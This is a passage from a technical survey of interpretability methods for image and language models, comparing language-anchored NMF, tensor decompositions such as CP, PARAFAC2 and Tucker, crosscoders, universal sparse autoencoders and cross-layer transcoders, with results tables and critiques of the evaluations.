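With all these methods, someone still has to name each factor by looking at its top images. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names instead. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions, such as "pointy ears" or "green eyes" for a cat. The program then draws a small red circle at each point of a 7 × 7 grid on the image and uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how well each circled image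 matches each description. This gives a map for every concept.

The maps form the matrix H, with one row per position, as in DFF. The program keeps H fixed and looks only for the directions V that best rebuild the layer's activations:

$$
\min_{V\ge0}\tfrac12\|B-HV\|_F^2
$$

With H fixed, the problem is convex, so the random start doesn't affect the result as it does in ordinary NMF. For a new image, the program keeps V fixed and estimates new weights from the network's activations. The procedure, which Akash and colleagues call Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), leaves the classifier unchanged.

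They compared it with the earlier methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, far more than the ten classes in the FACE experiments:

| Method | Predictions preserved | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Insertion measures how quickly the right answer returns when concepts are added in order of importance, and deletion measures how quickly it disappears when they are removed. FACE also had the better deletion score on photographs of places. On images of the retina, LAD led by 0.954 to 0.863. Akash and colleagues suggest this is because signs of eye disease occupy small regions that match the named concepts well.

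Preserving most of the predictions is not demanding here, because each factorisation covers a single class. Even the average activation of that class might lead to the right answer for most of its images. The deletion score depends partly on how the factors divide the evidence. If 25 factors each supplied a twenty-fifth of it, removing the first would hardly matter. A factorisation that put all the evidence into one factor would score much higher without describing the network any better.

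Akash and colleagues then let the program learn H as well, which turns the method back into ordinary NMF. The deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They take this to show that language steers the factorisation towards directions that matter to the classifier. But the maps were no longer tied to language or fixed, and either change could have lowered the score. Running the method with fixed maps from the wrong descriptions, or with smooth random maps, would separate the two effects.

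That control is important because, in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, sparse autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well for interpretability as trained ones. Comparing the final maps with outlined parts, as Collins and colleagues did, would also help. The program re-estimates the weights for each new image, so the map labelled "pointy ears" may no longer cover the ears.

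### Keeping the grid intact

DFF treats the positions of a layer as an unordered list. Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *CNN Interpretability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, keep them in a grid. They use the Tucker decomposition, which approximates a block of numbers with a separate set of patterns for each of its dimensions. For an activation at row x, column y and channel z, it has the form

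$$
A_{xyz}\approx\sum_{a,b,e}G_{abe}\,R_{xa}\,C_{yb}\,K_{ze}
$$

R contains patterns along the rows, C along the columns and K across the channels, while G gives the strength of each combination. A patch of activity in one corner needs only one row pattern and one column pattern, while a diagonal stripe needs several of each.

Bouayed and colleagues use the result to highlight the important objects in an image. They compare it with EigenCAM, which applies a singular value decomposition without making full use of the grid, and report an improvement of about 50% in interpretability. Combining all the patterns, rather than using only the leading one, gave the best results on networks trained without class labels. Like joint factorisation, the method itself needs no labels.

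This supports Saini and Papalexakis's suspicion that flattening loses useful structure, although the task is different. Bouayed and colleagues want to find the main object in an image, and a map can show that object well without separating its concepts. The Tucker decomposition also allows negative numbers unless the analyst rules them out, so its patterns can cancel each other.

### NMF and sparse autoencoders

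A sparse autoencoder computes the weights for an activation vector a in one step and then rebuilds the vector from them. In a common design,

$$
u=\max(0,\,Ea+e),\qquad \hat a=uV+b
$$

Training adjusts the matrices E and V and the constants e and b to reduce the difference between a and â while keeping most entries of u at zero. The weights are non-negative, as in NMF, but the directions in V can contain negative numbers, so a concept can lower some activations and raise others. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has channels, often many thousands, whereas the NMF methods in this section use a few dozen concepts per class.

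The two approaches can describe the same data differently. Suppose a layer with two channels produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). NMF with two factors describes the last as the sum of the first two. A sparse autoencoder with three dictionary entries, only one of which may be active at a time, gives the last its own entry. If the first two mean "stripes" and "horse shape", the third might mean "zebra". Both methods fit the data exactly, so the reconstruction error can't show whether the network treats "zebra" as a separate concept.

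The choice of method depends partly on the size of the problem. For one class and a few hundred images, NMF is quick and gives a list short enough to read. For all the classes together, 25 factors force unrelated things to share a direction, so the larger dictionary of a sparse autoencoder becomes attractive. Once trained, a sparse autoencoder also gives the weights for a new image without solving a least-squares problem. However, training it takes more data and computing, and someone has to interpret thousands of entries.

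The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from work on language models. Their neurons often produce negative activations, so in 2025 Or Shafran, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva used semi-NMF on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, with pieces of text in place of image positions. They reported that its directions were better than those of sparse autoencoders at steering the models' output towards a chosen concept. Steering tests whether a direction affects the output, which giving the direction a plausible name can't show, but it doesn't test whether the directions together fully describe the layer.

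For image classifiers, the question is still open in 2026. FACE and LAD both build on NMF and are evaluated mainly against other NMF methods, and neither has a sparse autoencoder among its main baselines. A fair comparison of NMF with sparse autoencoders would use the same layer, images and number of active concepts per image for both. It would also include a dictionary of random directions, to show what score the activations give without learned concepts.

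## Other models that share factors across layers or networks

The main advantage of joint factorisation is that it gives each image a single description that holds for every layer, which is lost when each layer is analysed separately. Several other models keep a shared description but restrict it in different ways. Tensor models arrange the activations in a multidimensional array instead of a matrix, which can make the factors unique. Crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders use thousands of factors instead of about 20, and learn them from far more data.

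### The CP decomposition

A tensor is a table with three or more dimensions. The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition approximates a three-dimensional tensor by a sum of d terms, each of which multiplies one number from each of three matrices:

$$
T_{abc}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{d}U_{ar}V_{br}C_{cr}
$$

As Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, point out, this amounts to factorising several matrices together. With the last index fixed at c, the slice of the tensor is

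$$
T_{::c}\approx U\,\mathrm{diag}(C_{c1},\dots,C_{cd})\,V^\top
$$

All slices share U and V, and differ only in the strength of each factor. If the slices were layers, every layer would need the same neuron patterns, differing only in scale. Joint factorisation shares only F and gives each layer its own O_j.

This restriction usually makes the factors unique except for their order and scale. The simplest condition Borsoi and colleagues give for uniqueness is that the columns of U are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the columns of V are too, and no two columns of C are proportional. Under this condition, the factors are unique even if they contain negative numbers.

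An earlier example had two exact solutions for the same data:

$$
D=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad
A=\begin{pmatrix}6&4&2\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

Suppose D and A are the two slices of a tensor, so that matching rows refer to the same thing. In the first solution, P has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and O has the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1). Each column of O is a multiple of the matching column of P, as the CP model requires. In the second solution, the first columns of P and O are (3, 1) and (6, 1), which are not proportional, so the CP model rules it out.

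It also rules out all other solutions. The only matrix M with A = MD is

$$
M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

In a CP decomposition with two factors, M must multiply each column of U by a single number, so those columns are eigenvectors of M. The eigenvalues, 2 and 1, are different, which determines the eigenvectors up to scale. If both factors had doubled from D to A, M would double every vector, so every direction would be an eigenvector and the columns of U would again be ambiguous. The condition on C excludes this case.

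However, pixel 1 and neuron 1 are normally unrelated. Most layers also differ in size, and even layers of the same size need not have corresponding rows.

### Coupling a layer's tensor to the pixels

A more natural tensor uses the dimensions that a convolutional layer already has. With k for the image, c for the channel and x for the position, the model for one layer is

$$
T_{kcx}\approx\sum_{r}F_{rk}\,K_{cr}\,S_{xr}
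$$

Each factor now has a list of channel weights in K and a map of positions in S. The pixels can enter through the same F. Fitting a tensor and a matrix with a common factor matrix is called coupled matrix and tensor factorisation, the subject of *All-at-once Optimization for Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations*, by Acar, Kolda and Dunlavy (2011). Here it gives

$$
\min\;\sum_i\|D_i-P_iF\|_F^2+\sum_{k,c,x}\Bigl(T_{kcx}-\sum_rF_{rk}K_{cr}S_{xr}\Bigr)^2
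$$

This is Saini and Papalexakis's objective for one layer, with a restriction on O_j. Each column of O_j, folded back into a table of channels and positions, must be the outer product of one list of channel weights and one spatial map. In the first stage of ResNet-18, each factor then needs 64 + 1,024 = 1,088 numbers instead of 65,536.

The model is also a restricted form of Deep Feature Factorization. A factor's heat map has the same shape in every image and varies only in brightness.

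An exact solution is unique if the rows of F are independent, the channel lists are independent, and no two factors have proportional maps. The pixel patterns are then also unique, because P_i = D_iFᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹. In the plain matrix model, uniqueness depends instead on the pattern of zeros in the factors.

The restriction does not suit every pattern. Suppose a layer has one channel for sky and one for grass, and landscapes activate the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Joint factorisation can represent this with one factor, but the CP model needs two because the channels have different maps. The tensor does not solve the problem of moving objects either. In the earlier example of one stroke in four positions, CP still needs four factors because every factor has a fixed map.

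Borsoi and colleagues also warn that finding the best CP approximation is ill-posed and, in general, NP-hard, although simple local methods often work well. As with the matrix model, an analyst would still have to repeat the fit from different starting points.

Existing software covers much of what such a model needs. According to *A Flexible Optimization Framework for Regularized Matrix-Tensor Factorizations with Linear Couplings* (2020), an older toolbox for coupled factorisation could constrain the entries only with upper and lower limits. Non-negativity is a lower limit of zero, so that toolbox could impose it. The framework in the 2020 paper also allows two blocks to have different factor matrices related by a linear transformation, which would help if one block described individual images and another contained only averages over groups of them.

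### PARAFAC2 for layers of different sizes

PARAFAC2 relaxes the CP model, as *PARAFAC2 AO-ADMM* (2021) explains, by letting the factors in one dimension change from slice to slice. That dimension can also have a different size in each slice, as layers do. Adapted from the form in *tPARAFAC2* (2024), the model for layers is

$$
A_j\approx O_j\,\Sigma_j\,F,\qquad O_j^\top O_j=\Phi\ \text{ for every layer } j
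$$

Σ_j is a diagonal matrix containing the strength of each factor in layer j. Without the condition on the right, O_j could absorb Σ_j, leaving the formula of joint factorisation. The condition requires the lengths of O_j's columns and the angles between them to be the same in every layer. According to *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (Zhao, Ziser and colleagues, 2023), Richard Harshman showed in 1972 that the solution is unique under this condition.

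For a neural network, this condition is hard to defend. Under PARAFAC2, the cosine similarity of factors r and s in layer j is

$$
c_{rs}=\frac{\Phi_{rs}}{\sqrt{\Phi_{rr}\Phi_{ss}}}
$$

which doesn't depend on j. Yet one of the main results of Saini and Papalexakis is that factors overlap less in deeper layers. If a tree factor and a people factor have a similarity of 0.6 in an early layer and 0.1 in a late one, no exact PARAFAC2 model can represent both. It would have to distort the patterns or leave the difference in the error.

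A penalty based on the PARAFAC2 condition would be less rigid than the condition itself, and would let an analyst trade some stability of the factors for the freedom to let their overlap change with depth. *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (2021) describes an earlier method that adds such a penalty to a non-negative coupled factorisation. The 2021 paper also introduces its own algorithm, which accepts a much wider range of constraints on the factors that vary between slices (here, the neuron patterns). *PARAFAC2-based Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations with Constraints* (2024) covers models that join PARAFAC2 to other blocks of data. In such a model, the layers could follow the PARAFAC2 condition while the pixels remained an ordinary matrix coupled through F.

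Saini and Papalexakis wrote in their second 2018 paper that they were experimenting with PARAFAC2 and that preliminary results agreed with those of the matrix model. They gave no figures and didn't specify which results agreed. At the time they were mainly studying the link between factorisation error and training quality, so the agreement may not extend to their later claim about overlap and depth. The 2020 and 2022 papers use the matrix model.

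### Separating shared factors from those of one block

Joint factorisation has no separate factors for variation that occurs in only one block, such as lighting that affects the pixels but not the activations. JIVE, short for joint and individual variation explained, adds them by splitting each block into a shared part, an individual part and noise. For a layer, this gives

$$
A_j\approx O_jF+Q_jG_j
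$$

F is the same for every block, while G_j belongs to layer j alone. To stop patterns from moving between the two parts, JIVE requires the shared and individual parts to be orthogonal. This is awkward to combine with NMF because two rows without negative numbers are orthogonal only if they are never both positive for the same image. A shared tree factor and an individual lighting factor couldn't both be active in a photograph of a sunlit tree, so a non-negative version would need a different rule.

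Structure-revealing data fusion keeps a single F but gives each factor a separate strength in each block:

$$
A_j\approx O_j\,\mathrm{diag}(s_{j1},\dots,s_{jd})\,F,\qquad \text{penalty: }\lambda\sum_{j,r}|s_{jr}|
$$

All columns of O_j and rows of F have length 1, so the strengths determine the scale. The penalty sets small strengths exactly to zero. A factor with nonzero strength only in the pixels describes something that the analysed layers don't reflect.

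These strengths would also remove the main drawback of the unit-length patterns that Saini and Papalexakis used in some experiments. In the worked example with two pixels and two neurons, strengths in the ratio 2 to 1 for the first factor and 1 to 3 for the second would bring the squared error back from 5 to 0.

With four blocks (the pixels and three layers), a factor could belong to any of 15 combinations of blocks. Fitting the strengths selects a combination for each factor, whereas JIVE in its basic form allows only factors shared by all blocks or confined to one. But the penalty removes factors that contribute little to the activations, even though the network may rely on small activations. The blocks also need comparable scales, or the penalty will remove factors first from the block with the smallest values.

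### A shared matrix for 33 languages

Zhao and colleagues used PARAFAC2 to compare language models. They trained one model on Wikipedia text in 33 languages and a separate model on each language alone. For each language ℓ, they ran the same words through the multilingual model and that language's own model. They stored the multilingual activations in a table Y_ℓ and the monolingual ones in a table Z_ℓ, each with one row per word.

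The words differ from language to language, so the tables have no common inputs that could play the part of the images in F. Zhao and colleagues removed the words by multiplying the tables, and factorised the results:

$$
\Omega_\ell=Z_\ell^\top Y_\ell\approx U_\ell\,\Sigma_\ell\,V^\top
$$

If the activations average zero, Ω_ℓ measures how strongly each dimension of one model varies with each dimension of the other. The shared matrix V therefore describes directions in the multilingual model, not inputs. The diagonal of Σ_ℓ gives the strength of each direction for language ℓ. Zhao and colleagues call this diagonal the language's signature, and take a high average of its values to mean that the multilingual model represents the language well. They repeated the analysis for each layer and for 17 grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense.

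The average signature fell significantly from the lower to the upper layers in 28 of the 33 languages. The differences between languages shrank up to layer 6 and then grew again, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as evidence for a language-neutral representation in the middle of the network.

Chinese and Japanese had much lower signatures than the other languages. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the writing systems were the cause, so they converted both languages to the Latin alphabet and retrained the models. Outside the embedding layer, where the model first turns text into numbers, the signatures of the two languages moved much closer to the rest. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. No published experiment with joint factorisation on images has changed the training data to test a specific explanation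 of a factor.

They also cut the training text to a tenth for one language at a time. The signatures of English and French, which have close relatives among the 33 languages, hardly changed. Those of Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, which have none, fell from 0.3 to nearly zero after the embedding layer.

Finally, they compared the signatures with outside information. A family tree of languages built from the signatures resembled linguists' own. The average signature in the last layer also correlated with how well XLM-R, a published multilingual model of the same design, performed in different languages. The correlation was 0.66 for labelling parts of speech and 0.36 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But some correlations were higher for models with other designs. On one retrieval task, which covered only four languages, the correlation was 0.96 for XLM and 0.83 for XLM-R.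 The signatures may therefore partly measure how difficult a language is for multilingual models in general.

### Crosscoders

Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, are closer to joint factorisation because they share a description of each input. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers of a network at once and rebuilds all of them from one list of weights. Most crosscoders analyse language models, where an input is a token, a word or part of a word. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, write the model as

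$$
z=\mathcal S\Bigl(\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{\ell}E_\ell^\top x_\ell+e\Bigr)\Bigr),\qquad
\hat x_\ell=B_\ell z+b_\ell
$$

Here x_ℓ is the activation vector of layer ℓ, and the entries of z are called latents. The function 𝒮 keeps only the largest entries. The decoder matrix B_ℓ corresponds to O_j, and z corresponds to a column of F.

| | Joint factorisation | Crosscoder of Demou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
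| What it rebuilds | pixels and chosen layers | chosen layers only |
| Weights for an input | a column of F, found by least squares | z, computed by a learned encoder |
| Patterns in a layer | O_j, no negative entries | B_ℓ, any sign |
| Number of patterns | 10 to 50 | 16,384 |
| Patterns active in one input | no limit | 64 on average |
| Size of a layer | up to tens of thousands of neurons | 768 to 2,304 dimensions |
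| Data | thousands of images | 300 to 500 million tokens |

A crosscoder has enough latents to represent rare features separately, but it then needs sparsity to avoid copying the activations. Because it does not model the pixels, the analyst has to interpret each latent from the inputs that activate it.

Stacking the layers turns a crosscoder into a sparse autoencoder for one long vector, just as stacking turns joint factorisation into ordinary NMF. The sparsity penalty can make a difference, however. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the penalty as

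$$
\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_\ell\|B_{\ell,i}\|_2
$$

where B_{ℓ,i} is latent i's pattern in layer ℓ. Suppose a feature appears in two layers with patterns of length 1. A single latent for both layers costs 2λ when its weight is 1, and two separate latents cost λ each, so sharing brings no saving. A penalty on the length of the stacked pattern would cost only √2 λ for the shared latent and would favour sharing. Demou and colleagues instead limited the number of active latents, which also favours sharing because one shared latent uses up one place instead of two.

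### Latents that only appear to span several layers

Earlier work found that the decoder patterns of a crosscoder latent tend to have similar lengths in all layers. This looks like evidence that each latent represents a feature of the whole network. Demou and colleagues tested this by setting one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and measuring how much each latent changed. With N_iℓ as the length of latent i's pattern in layer ℓ, and S_iℓ as the average relative change in the latent when layer ℓ is missing, they computed

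$$
c_i^{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{\sum_\ell N_{i\ell}}{\max_\ell N_{i\ell}},\qquad
c_i^{\mathrm{func}}=\frac{\sum_\ell S_{i\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{i\ell}}
$$

Both numbers range from 1, if everything comes from one layer, to the number of layers, if all contribute equally. Suppose removing one of eight layers changes a latent by 90%, and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%. The functional coherence is then (0.9 + 0.7)/0.9, or about 1.8.

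For eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the functional coherence was only about 2. A latent's patterns extended over nearly all eight layers, while its activation depended mostly on one or two.

Demou and colleagues made two changes. First, they stacked the encoder matrices into one tensor and the decoder matrices into another, and approximated each with a low-rank decomposition. All latents then draw their patterns from a common set of components, so training on one layer also affects the others. The main version uses tensor-ring decomposition, which allows more varied combinations than the CP decomposition used in another version. Second, they randomly set 5% of the layer inputs to zero during training but still trained the model to reconstruct every layer.

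Neither change alone increased functional coherence for Pythia-410M, but together they roughly doubled it. The increase is partly due to the choice of test, since the training removes layers the same way the measurement does.

A separate test used each model's latents to recognise categories of text, such as the topic of a news article or the language of a sentence. For each category, it chose the one latent that separated the examples best. The F1 scores, averaged over six tasks, combine how many examples the latent finds with how many of its detections are correct, on a scale up to 100:

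| Language model | Sparse autoencoder per layer | Crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Demou and colleagues emphasise gains of 10 to 30 points, but these come from the version without masking. The higher coherence requires masking, which lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points, so latents that depend on more layers did not improve category recognition.

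Factorisation also reduced the squared reconstruction error by roughly 30 to 50%, but on Gemma 2 2B, separate sparse autoencoders had a lower error (1.58, against 2.03 for the factorised crosscoder without masking). A language model rated between 1,195 and 3,319 latents as having a clear meaning in the masked version, compared with 128 to 405 in the standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are not always reliable, and they trained each version only once.

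Low functional coherence also doesn't prove that a feature exists in only one or two layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. The crosscoder can therefore detect a feature from one layer's activations and use it to help reconstruct all eight layers. Functional coherence measures which layers the crosscoder uses to detect a feature, and the network may represent that feature in other layers too.

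### Whether large weights in O_j could mislead

Joint factorisation has no encoder, so a factor can't ignore a layer in quite the same way. With the patterns fixed and only one factor, the best weight for an image is

$$
f=\frac{\sum_j o_j^\top a_j}{\sum_j\|o_j\|^2}
$$

where a_j is the image's column in A_j and the pixels count as a further block. If the factor fits every layer well, setting layer j to zero lowers f by the fraction ‖o_j‖²/Σ‖o_j‖². With patterns of length 3, 2 and 1 in three layers, the norm coherence is 6/3 = 2, and the functional coherence is 14/9, or about 1.6. The dependence is more concentrated than the lengths suggest, but the layer with the longest pattern is also the one that matters most.

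With several factors, this is no longer certain. Suppose layer 1 has one neuron, and both factors give it a weight of 3. Layer 2 has two neurons, and each factor gives a weight of 1 to a different one:

$$
O_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad O_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

An image produces an activation of 3 in layer 1 and (1, 0) in layer 2. The layer 2 activations alone fix the image's weights on the two factors at (1, 0), while any two weights that add up to 1 fit the layer 1 activation equally well. Only layer 2 therefore distinguishes the factors, even though both have much larger values in layer 1.

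Large weights can also appear in layers that had almost no influence on a factor. Once F is known, the best O_j depends only on F and A_j, so later layers still receive patterns even if the pixels or an early layer dominate the objective and determine F. Even a factor with randomly chosen images would usually get large weights, because many neurons have a positive average activation. Large weights in three layers are therefore not enough to show that all three represent a concept.

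A better test would leave out one layer at a time and predict it from the remaining blocks, just as the earlier test predicts activations from pixels. If a factor's weights stay the same and the prediction is accurate, the missing layer contained the same information as the others. If the weights change greatly, the factor depended on that layer. Setting the layer to zero, as Demou and colleagues did, mixes these two cases because the zeros themselves pull the weights down.

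### One dictionary for three vision models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) shared a code between networks instead of layers. They analysed the final layers of three vision transformers that had been trained differently. ViT had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, SigLIP had learned to match images with text, and DinoV2 had learned without labels to produce consistent descriptions of different views of an image.

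Each network m has its own encoder and decoder:

$$
Z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W^{(m)}(A^{(m)}-b^{(m)})\bigr),\qquad \hat A^{(n)}=ZB^{(n)}\ \text{ for every network } n
$$

TopK keeps only the K largest entries for each input. At each training step, the program picks one network at random, computes the code from its activations alone, and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three. This is like masking all the inputs except one, so the same latents have to be computable from each network separately. A crosscoder's encoder, by contrast, can rely on whichever layer is most convenient.

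With 6,144 latents, a code from one network explained part of the variance in the others, although each network's code reconstructed its own activations best. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three networks. The visualised latents included simple colours, dog faces, bolts and groups of animal faces. A few were active in only one network, and some specific to DinoV2 responded to converging perspective lines and the corners of box-like objects.

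Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most universal concepts are also the most important. Across all latents, the number of times a latent was active in all three networks at once correlated at 0.63 with its contribution to the reconstruction. Among latents with more than 1,000 such occurrences, the correlation was 0.89. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a latent that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three networks and also has a higher average activation, which increases its measured contribution. Comparing latents that are active equally often would be a fairer test. A latent's contribution to the reconstruction also doesn't show how much a network's answers depend on the concept.

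Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with sparse autoencoders trained on each network alone. After matching, 38% of the patterns for ViT had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a separately learned one, as did 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. None of the random patterns in their baseline did. The researchers suggest that shared training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start often preserves fewer than half of its features. Without a comparison between two autoencoders trained separately on the same network, this instability could explain much of the difference between the shared and separate dictionaries.

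Joint factorisation could compare networks in the same way, using the same formula. The blocks would be layers from a ResNet and a VGG, with the same probe images in the same order. The layers could differ in size, and their positions would not have to match, because each column covers the whole image. A factor with strong patterns in both networks would still need the leave-one-out test, since similar photographs are likely to produce some common structure in any two networks.

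### Models that keep the order of the layers

In all these models, a later layer can influence the description of an earlier one. Cross-layer transcoders remove this possibility. They predict the output of each multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of every transformer layer, from sparse codes computed in that layer and the ones before it. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied them to CLIP, using

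$$
\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j}z_iW^{i\to j}
$$

Here z_i is the code at layer i, and each term is one earlier layer's contribution to layer j. Swapping two layers would change this model but not the objective of joint factorisation.

On CIFAR-100, which Saini and Papalexakis also used, the transcoders explained 89 to 94% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over the layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions and ran the rest of the network, letting errors build up from layer to layer. The network kept its classification accuracy in some settings, especially when they replaced only later layers, or only the outputs for the token that summarises the image. The contributions for this token came from many layers, while those for image patches came mostly from the same layer. Keeping only the four most important of the 12 layers' contributions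 to the final representation recovered the original accuracy, and removing the most important one reduced it substantially.

Success in one setting doesn't guarantee it in others, though. Barez and colleagues cite a result for an 18-layer language model in which replacing all MLP outputs preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. The method is also large. According to their formula, a network with L layers of width w and codes e times as wide needs

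$$
\frac{ew^2}{2}\,(L^2+3L)
$$

parameters. For the 12 layers of width 768 in these CLIP models, with codes 16 times as wide, this comes to about 850 million, roughly ten times as many as the image network itself. Joint factorisation of the first three stages of ResNet-18 with 20 factors needs only about 2.4 million numbers, but it can't show which earlier activations produced the later ones.
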